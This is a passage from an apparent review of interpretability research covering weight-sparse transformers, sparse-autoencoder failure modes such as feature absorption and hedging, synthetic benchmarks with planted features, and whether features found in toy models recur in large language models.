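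The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. This is partly because the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. These units are inefficient on scattered weights. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect large improvements from better software, but they don't believe weight-sparse models can ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, whereas the largest SoLU model had about 50 billion parameters.

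Since the most capable models will remain dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

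### Neurons, circuits and weights

A model can have readable circuits without having readable neurons. Gao and colleagues' search uses prompts from a single task, so a neuron with a clear role in that task may have a different role in other text. When they checked the nodes of the string circuit on the full range of training data, only some were monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other roles, though much less than in dense models.

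Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels of activity: outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list. A person can still understand this node because its levels have a natural order, but a label such as "inside a list" would not fully describe it.

Readable neurons don't guarantee readable circuits. A neuron in a SoLU model still connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so knowing what activates it doesn't explain how the model computed that activation or how later layers use it. In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues note that a model such as GPT-3 has millions of neurons. Even reliable labels for all of them wouldn't provide an overall picture without some way of organising them.

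Individual weights are even harder to explain, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes tests on one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

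The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, at least 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero ones can be explained, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative. Explaining weights one at a time also leaves a problem that Elhage and colleagues had with the attention-only transformer, where every table entry had a meaning but nobody had a short summary of what the model had learned.

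### The 2023 verdict

Bricken and colleagues called the attempt to build models without superposition "fundamentally non-viable", because they expected cross-entropy training to produce polysemantic neurons in any architecture. None of these results contradicts that claim. Features seem to have remained hidden in the SoLU models' weak activations. Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, and those networks were not language models. The weight-sparse transformers were trained on cross-entropy and still have polysemantic nodes.

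The weight-sparse transformers weaken the broader conclusion that the approach is a dead end. For simple tasks in small code models, Gao and colleagues have come close to the research tool that Bricken and colleagues hoped for, and they used their explanation of one circuit to correctly predict a mistake in dense models.

The weight-sparse models restricted weights, whereas Bricken and colleagues had tried to make activations sparse, in the extreme case with one active neuron. A moderate limit on activations also helped the weight-sparse models, but a strict one gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size. Sparse weights allowed more neurons to be active before features became polysemantic. Gao and colleagues suggest that experts could help in a similar way, since a model that uses only some of its weights on each token might be able to have more nonzero weights without computing in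 superposition.

They offer two possible explanations for the polysemantic nodes that remain. Sharing a few nodes among several concepts may be better for the model, as the argument from cross-entropy implies. Or the models may be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units, while the dictionaries of large sparse autoencoders have millions. In the example with eight features, dedicated neurons did as well as shared ones once there were enough neurons, so much wider models might have fewer polysemantic nodes. Testing this would take a lot of compute with the current training method, because it still computes updates for the weights that are zero.

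## Testing feature-finding methods where the right answer is known

Researchers can also use simplified models to test feature-finding methods. They generate data from features they choose, run a method such as the sparse autoencoder on the data, and compare the features it finds with the ones they chose.

### Recovering planted features

In December 2022, ten months before Bricken and colleagues published their one-layer dictionaries, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested the method on synthetic data. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, picked random directions to serve as features, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each data point was a weighted sum of a few features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the sparse autoencoder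 only on the data points.

The team didn't expect this to work as well as it did. The autoencoder might have reconstructed the data well with directions unrelated to the ones behind them. To measure recovery, they used the mean max cosine similarity. For a set $F$ of planted features and a dictionary $D$, it is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{\mathbf{f} \in F}\, \max_{\mathbf{d} \in D}\, \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{d}) .$$

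The score is the average, across planted features, of each feature's cosine similarity to its closest dictionary entry. A score of 1 means every planted feature has an exact copy in the dictionary. Low scores are harder to interpret because some similarity occurs by chance. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about a third with any given feature. Extra entries don't lower the score, so a dictionary with every planted feature and thousands of meaningless directions would still score 1.

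The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when the sparsity penalty was in the right range, which spanned nearly a factor of ten. This worked even when the dictionary was up to eight times too large. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary is right.

An entry with the right direction can still have the wrong activation. Suppose a feature's true activation is 2 and the penalty coefficient is 1. An activation of $x$ then gives a loss of $(2-x)^2 + x$, which is lowest at $x = 1.5$. The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the activation, even when the data contains no other features.

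Nobody knows the right penalty or dictionary size for a language model in advance, so the Conjecture team looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the answer. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. On synthetic data, these signs picked out the correct settings. On a six-layer language model, they were unclear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, and even the largest had no unused entries. One of the researchers later suspected that they had trained these autoencoders too briefly. In a follow-up on a tiny language model, with a residual stream only 16 dimensions wide, the patterns looked much more like those from synthetic data.

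Having twice as many features as dimensions is also mild superposition. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four current autoencoder designs. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of its largest activations on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data. When feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

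TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the problem lay in the other designs or their training. With unequal frequencies, no design recovered even half of the features, and the cause is less clear. A feature that occurs three times in a million inputs contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so perhaps no method that trains on this error could find it. The test is demanding even with equal frequencies, because the limit from compressed sensing, $n\,p\ln(1/p)$, is about 100 here, the same as the number of dimensions, though the limit leaves out a constant factor.

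### Absorption

Some failures don't require superposition. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one feature is always present when another is. For example, the feature "starts with S" is always present when the word is "short".

Let $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the directions of the general and specific features. A word like "sun" produces the activation vector $\mathbf{g}$, and "short" produces $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$. With a separate dictionary entry for each feature, "short" has a sparsity penalty of 2. If the specific entry instead points halfway between the two features, along $(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct "short" by itself, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41, as in the example with "the" and physics.

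This requires the general entry to be off on "short". Its encoder can do this by using the direction $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The autoencoder still reconstructs both words perfectly, with a smaller penalty. The entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general feature.

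Training can get there gradually. Let the general entry read $\mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{s}$ and the specific entry point along $\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$, rescaled to length one. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the penalty for "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove the same thing without fixing the length of the entries, in which case the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

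In another experiment, an autoencoder with four entries was trained on four perpendicular features, one present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's entry switched off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's entry pointed along the sum of the two. Even when the rare feature occurred with the common one only 95 percent of the time, the common feature's entry still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

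The team used this toy model to explain something they had seen in Gemma-2 2B. One dictionary entry was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" entry strongly affected Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter. If the researchers removed the entry's component along the "starts with S" direction beforehand, switching it off had little effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer transformer has a similar gap on the prefix "al-".

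Absorption is easy to miss because researchers usually interpret an entry by reading the examples that activate it, which leaves out the examples where it should activate but doesn't. For instance, someone using such an entry to detect deceptive behaviour could find that every case it flagged was deceptive and still not know which cases it had missed.

### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a failure in which a dictionary entry for one feature also takes on part of another. This happens when the dictionary has fewer entries than there are features and the features are correlated. It is caused by the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty.

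A small calculation shows why. Suppose a dictionary has an entry that is active with strength 1 whenever feature A is present, and no entry for feature B. The autoencoder can't tell whether B is present, but it can lower its squared error by guessing. Its constant offset can supply B's average when A is absent, and A's entry can supply the rest. The best amount of B to add to A's entry is

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A) .$$

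If B is present 50 percent of the time when A is present and 10 percent of the time when A is absent, the entry for A should point along $A + 0.4B$, where 0.4 is the difference between the two rates. If A and B are independent, the difference is zero and the entry points along A alone.

Chanin and colleagues found that hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, and they think both conditions for it almost certainly hold in language models. Wider dictionaries should therefore reduce hedging, but in the study of Gemma they had more absorption.

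### Right outputs from a different computation

A transcoder is supposed to show how a layer computes its output, but it can produce the right output by a different method. Researchers at Anthropic illustrated this with a layer that computes absolute values and training data in which one input keeps recurring. A faithful transcoder has one feature for the positive values of each number and one for the negative values. If the recurring input contains three ones and otherwise zeros, three features are active and the sparsity penalty is 3. If the transcoder instead memorised the answer, using a single feature that recognises this input and outputs the whole result, the penalty would be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The other features would have to stay off on that input, which makes the transcoder somewhat less accurate elsewhere, so memorising lowers the training loss only if the input is common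 enough.

An ordinary transcoder can't depart very far from the model's own computation, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the model's true state after each. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since a feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known Boolean circuit to show that these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

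The incentive is visible in a circuit with three inputs that are 0 or 1. Suppose that a model's first layer computes $u$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and its second layer computes $w$, which is 1 if $u$ and $c$ are both 1. A faithful replacement has one feature in each layer, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use two features in the first layer:

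$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1)$$

The feature on the left is active only if all three inputs are 1, and it writes both $u$ and $w$. The feature on the right is active only if $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, and it writes only $u$. Both layers' outputs are correct for all eight possible inputs, and at most one feature is active at a time. But a graph of this replacement has no path from $u$ to $w$, even though the model computes $w$ from $u$.

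Researchers can catch this mistake by intervening in the original model. If they force $u$ to zero, $w$ disappears too. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of check when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. Researchers can also test inputs outside the training data. If the model computes $u$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, then for $a = 0.8$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, $u$ is 0.8, while the replacement gives 0.6. Passing this second check isn't conclusive, because two different computations can agree on every input.

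### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers can be mistaken about the right answer even in a toy model if they choose the task but the model learns its own solution. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a model in which 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. They called this compressed computation and wanted to use it to test methods for decomposing networks.

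A network that computed 50 of these functions exactly and output zero for the other 50 would have an average squared error of $1/12$, or about 0.083, per active input. (The mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ is $1/6$ for $x$ uniform between $-1$ and 1, and half of the functions would have this error.) The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs alike. It therefore seemed to use superposition to compute more functions than it had neurons.

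*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs as random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and it read the outputs back along the same directions, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target was

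$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the correction. The network did better than the simple solution because it fitted the second term. Its advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and vanished when $M$ was zero. When the researchers took a trained network and continued training without the leakage, its error immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution.

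The model was therefore a poor test, because a method that reported 100 separate ReLU computations would have matched the supposed ground truth even though the network wasn't performing them.

Later work repaired the model by removing the leakage and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. If a network can either get one output right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7, the squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48. With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well and identified each input by a combination of five to seven neurons. With squared error, it still ignored half of the inputs. The researchers also built a network by hand from similar combinations, and its loss was only about 12 percent higher than the trained network's, which is good evidence that they now know how the trained network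 works.

The dispute was only about this model, and computation in superposition is possible in principle. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) proves that for a broad class of tasks a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ features. This bound allows for far more features than neurons, but it doesn't show that training will find such a solution. The dispute also doesn't affect the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had no leakage and used a final ReLU to remove interference.

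### Planted circuits and decomposed weights

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty about the solution by planting the circuit too. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a set of partly synthetic transformers for testing methods that search for circuits. It doesn't directly help test sparse autoencoders, because that requires known features. An easier option is to train a model on a task that it can solve in only one known way.

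Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, took the second approach to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. The version they extended writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^T ,$$

each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For every input, the method estimates each piece's importance as a number between 0 and 1. It then sets the piece's strength at random between that number and 1, and trains the decomposition to keep the model's output the same. If a piece has an importance of zero, it should make no difference whether the piece is on, off or in between. The method also tries to give as few pieces as possible any importance. Since the pieces have to add up to the original weights, a decomposition has less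 freedom than a transcoder to invent its own computation.

Earlier tests had used toy models without attention over a sequence. Christensen and Smith trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on random tokens, with a special token placed in the middle and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance, which requires an induction head. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. It needed one piece each for five of the six attention matrices and eleven for the sixth, which carries the answer to the end of the sequence. That matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single direction can't easily do.

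The decomposed model's attention was almost identical to the original's in the second layer but differed noticeably in the first. The training loss covered only the final prediction, so attention at positions that don't affect that prediction may have been free to change.

The next test applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. It found 96 active pieces. Suppressing two that were active on parts of Bryant's name made "basketball" much less likely and left the golf sentence mostly unaffected. Suppressing a piece for "Woods" did the same for "golf", although the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous golfer.

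There is no known circuit in GPT-2 Small to compare these pieces with. Suppressing a piece shows that it affects the fact, but Christensen and Smith acknowledge earlier findings that editing a model in places where it doesn't store a fact can still change that fact. With only two examples, most of the model is also unused, and the decomposition can write new computation into the spare pieces. A method that preserves the original weights therefore isn't automatically faithful to the model, and Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this new computation.

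### Benchmarks with more realistic features

Most tests with planted features have been small and different from one another, which makes their results hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a larger standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature occurs in between 0.05 and 40 percent of inputs, and about 34 are active at a time. Two thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings, as "dog" and "bird" might under "animal". There are also weaker correlations throughout.

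The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of planted features, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer entries than there are features. The benchmark treats each entry as a detector for the planted feature it matches best and computes its F1 score. This score combines the share of the entry's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The best design reached about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

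The Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, found the features best, although its reconstructions were relatively poor. Matching pursuit, which chooses dictionary entries one at a time to fit whatever is left over, reconstructed the input well but found the features poorly. As the researchers increased superposition, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse, because it was using the overlaps between features to fit the data more closely.

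Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of sparse autoencoders, not the assumption that features are linear. Their experiment supports only the first part of this conclusion. It shows that autoencoders struggle even where features are linear by construction, but it can't show that features in language models are linear, so the linearity assumption could also be a problem.

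Planted features can also test the measures researchers use to compare dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic model and added a perfect one and some deliberately broken ones. A good measure should give higher scores to dictionaries closer to the planted features. For one popular measure, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, and check how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the entries most associated with gender. When many entries were switched off, worse dictionaries tended to score higher. On Gemma's activations, scores on this measure and a related one could also fall as training went on. Chanin advises against using either. He couldn't test automated explanations like those Bricken and colleagues used, because planted features have no meaning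 that a language model could describe.

### How much success and failure count

Tests on data with planted features give a method favorable conditions. Every feature is a fixed direction, the activations are sparse sums of features, and researchers can generate as much data as they want. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a "lower-bound test". A method that can't find linear features when all the features are linear is unlikely to work in a language model.

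A success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than a failure, because it depends on favourable conditions. The data have exactly the form of the autoencoder decoder's output, a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. The Conjecture result showed that training can find the right directions if they exist. It couldn't show whether a language model has such directions, and an autoencoder trained on the model's activations would produce a dictionary either way.

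The argument from failure also requires the synthetic data to be easier than real data in every way that matters. Absorption meets this condition well, since it needs only a hierarchy, which language certainly has, and the predicted gaps appear in Gemma. The argument is weaker for the 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Related features in language models tend to cluster, and their interference can be helpful, so random directions might be harder to recover than real ones. It is also unclear whether any method without labels could come close to 0.974 on SynthSAEBench with a quarter as many entries as features.

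The strongest argument for trusting successful tests is that researchers can check whether the synthetic data resemble real data. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including the strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders. These patterns persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the features' correlations, frequencies and hierarchies. If methods behave alike on both kinds of data, an improvement on one is some evidence of an improvement on the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest building synthetic models on rival assumptions, such as features that lie on curved surfaces, and seeing which of them makes autoencoders behave as they do on language models. This would test the assumptions about features as well as the methods for finding them.

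This reply requires reliable measurements of autoencoders trained on language models, and those are still poor. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders trained on Gemma, the standard measures ranked them in moderately similar orders, with a correlation of 0.44. For autoencoders that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.08. Researchers can therefore confirm a synthetic benchmark's results for large differences between designs, but not yet for the small differences that most new proposals involve.

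## Which findings held in large models

As in the small systems, sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in large language models, and superposition seems to be common. Two other findings have held with qualifications. Features still split as the dictionary grows, but the narrower features they split into depend on the dictionary's size. Many features also recur across training runs, but others don't. Two expectations have failed: that a large enough dictionary would produce one true list of features, and that every feature is a single direction.

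### Interpretable features at scale

Researchers found interpretable features in larger models almost immediately. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with several layers, independently of the work on the one-layer transformer. In 2024, OpenAI trained them on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million features, compared with the 4,096 that Bricken and colleagues analysed in detail.

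Lindsey and colleagues have since used such features to trace the Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites other uses, including debugging deployed language models and looking for signs of disease in a model trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes to DNA.

Interpretable structure can also be found without a dictionary. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look only at whether each value in the residual stream is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they take 50 example words and find the dimensions whose signs best separate these words from the rest of the vocabulary. They then score any token by the share of these signs that it matches. In four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this method separated a concept's words from other words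 almost perfectly, with no training. In running text, separation ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is consistent with the argument that single dimensions of the stream have no reason to mean anything, because signs carry information whichever axes one chooses. If two vectors are at an angle $\theta$, a random axis gives them opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so vectors 60 degrees apart agree on about two thirds of their signs. Counting matching signs over many dimensions therefore gives a rough measure of the angle. The result is good evidence that related words have similar directions in large models. To show that the individual dimensions matter, one would have to rotate the stream at random and find that the method works less well.

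### Superposition and the width of a model

Nobody can count the features of a large model, so superposition is hard to confirm directly. Liu, Liu and Gore tested a consequence of it in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). If unit vectors point in random directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared dot product of any two averages $1/m$. Doubling the width $m$ therefore halves the typical interference, and if interference causes most of the loss, the part it causes should halve too.

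Liu and colleagues first studied a toy autoencoder, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss came mostly from the features that the network had dropped, so it depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, for many distributions of feature frequency. They then looked at several families of open language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width also falls roughly as $1/m$.

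Researchers already knew that larger models have lower loss, so the toy model didn't predict something new here. But matching the exponent is a more demanding test than the resemblances that Elhage and colleagues listed, because the toy model could easily have given the wrong one. However, wider models in a family are usually deeper as well, so width may not explain all of the drop in loss. The measurements of overlap also treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The directions for 50,000 tokens can't all be perpendicular in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, whatever the model has learned, so the overlaps don't show how many features an MLP layer represents.

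### Splitting, and the search for a true list

In the one-layer transformer, the base64 feature had already split into three, and it split into many more when the dictionary grew to 16,384 features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with a few broader features. If so, dictionary size would matter less than it seemed to, because a small dictionary would summarise a large one.

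The researchers had already seen that feature splitting didn't produce a simple tree, because features in one dictionary could both split and merge to form the features of the next.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that don't divide further. It uses eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small and two dictionaries for the larger Gemma 2 2B.

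One test of whether a dictionary is complete is to add features to it from a larger dictionary. Reconstruction improves if an added feature carries new information and gets worse if the smaller dictionary already covers it, because the same information then appears twice. In GPT-2, the features that helped were mostly those whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary half the size. One was a feature for "make sure", whose closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 had close counterparts among the smaller dictionary's 768 features, so some must have shared a counterpart. Larger dictionaries therefore both divide features that a smaller dictionary already has and add information that it lacks.

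Leask and colleagues tested whether features divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. They described each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary as a combination of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. The entries for the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's entries, GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

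The entries also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine the features of small ones. The sparsity penalty would encourage this, since it can be lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones.

The experiment shows that the feature directions have parts in common, but not whether the model computes "Einstein" from those parts. The second autoencoder's entries explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of each feature remained unaccounted for. Related features also tend to have similar directions. Even if the model's Einstein feature were indivisible, its direction could be close to those of other German scientists, and a second autoencoder would then find the shared part.

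There is a stronger argument against the conjecture, at least for autoencoders that use the penalty from the one-layer study. Suppose that a dictionary reconstructs an activation vector exactly as $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$, where every $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one and no $f_i$ is negative. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \le \sum_i f_i .$$

The right-hand side is the penalty, and it is smallest when a single feature points in the direction of $\mathbf{x}$. An unlimited dictionary could therefore lower its loss by giving every activation vector its own feature, which would make the dictionary a list of inputs. In practice the encoder is too simple to distinguish every input, and nobody trains an unlimited dictionary, but the loss still favors such a list over a fixed set of true features.

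Feature splitting also occurs in models larger than the one-layer transformer, but the hope of finding a final list of features has not held up. The problem seems to come from the method, since the same incentive for sparsity produces absorption in toy data with known features. An early sign of it appeared in the one-layer experiment, where larger dictionaries kept adding features. Leask and colleagues, who studied only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries, advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

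### Agreement between training runs

The one-layer study found similar features in two separately trained transformers. Some features also recurred across methods. Base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals each have a neuron in one-layer SoLU models and a feature in the dictionaries. Agreement should be easier to get in later studies, which kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Any disagreement must then come from the autoencoder.

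Autoencoders trained on the same data agreed less than many researchers expected. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

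Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. A single run can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about, and inspecting its dictionary doesn't reveal that they are missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

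Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that much better agreement is possible. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders trained on language-model activations. The two results are closer than they appear, because an average includes the partial similarity of pairs that fall below a threshold. If 60 percent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 percent of the features would count as shared.

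Song and colleagues also explain when agreement should be possible. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at a time, and that no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same activation vector. If the data cover enough combinations, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder given the correct number of active features recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty.

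On a real model, the ranking of the two designs reverses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. They then compared several designs at similar levels of sparsity:

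| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, the design used for the one-layer transformer, have the highest agreement between runs but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with this design, and with smaller dictionaries. The good agreement found in 2023 may therefore be partly due to the choice of autoencoder, as well as to the simplicity of the model. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, because a penalty that favours absorption would favour it in every run and could produce the same mistake each time.

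Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Even when the researchers compensated by removing four unstable features for every stable one, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automated explanations of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. Longer training made more features stable at first, but about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

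The unstable features together occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders tended to find the plane itself. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which breaks the condition in Song and colleagues' theorem. Different combinations of those directions can produce the same vector, so the data don't determine which directions are the features.

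This small system explains why some features in a larger model are unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. Their method also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. Few features were stable in the random-weight model, even though automated explanations could still score well. Checking whether features reappear across seeds is therefore a useful addition to the random-weight controls from the one-layer study.

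Researchers have also found a broader kind of recurrence by comparing whole subspaces. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) began with three one-layer transformers that learned to predict a random sequence with four possible states, in which each state depends only on the one before. The models' weights had almost nothing in common, but in each model Schiffman found three dimensions out of 64 that were enough to preserve its accuracy. Removing them reduced accuracy to chance. Three dimensions are expected, because four points need at most three after subtracting their average. The three models' subspaces were almost perpendicular, also as expected, because separately trained models have no common axes. After a change of coordinates, the subspaces held nearly the same information.

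Schiffman then applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. Removing it made subject-verb agreement worse, and reversing it made the models write the wrong form throughout a passage. The directions also matched across models. This is one of the few studies to apply the same test to one-layer and large transformers, and the result held in both. The task makes this less surprising, because grammatical number has two values in English and the method searched for whatever affected a single score, the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". These findings don't show that large models share most of their features.

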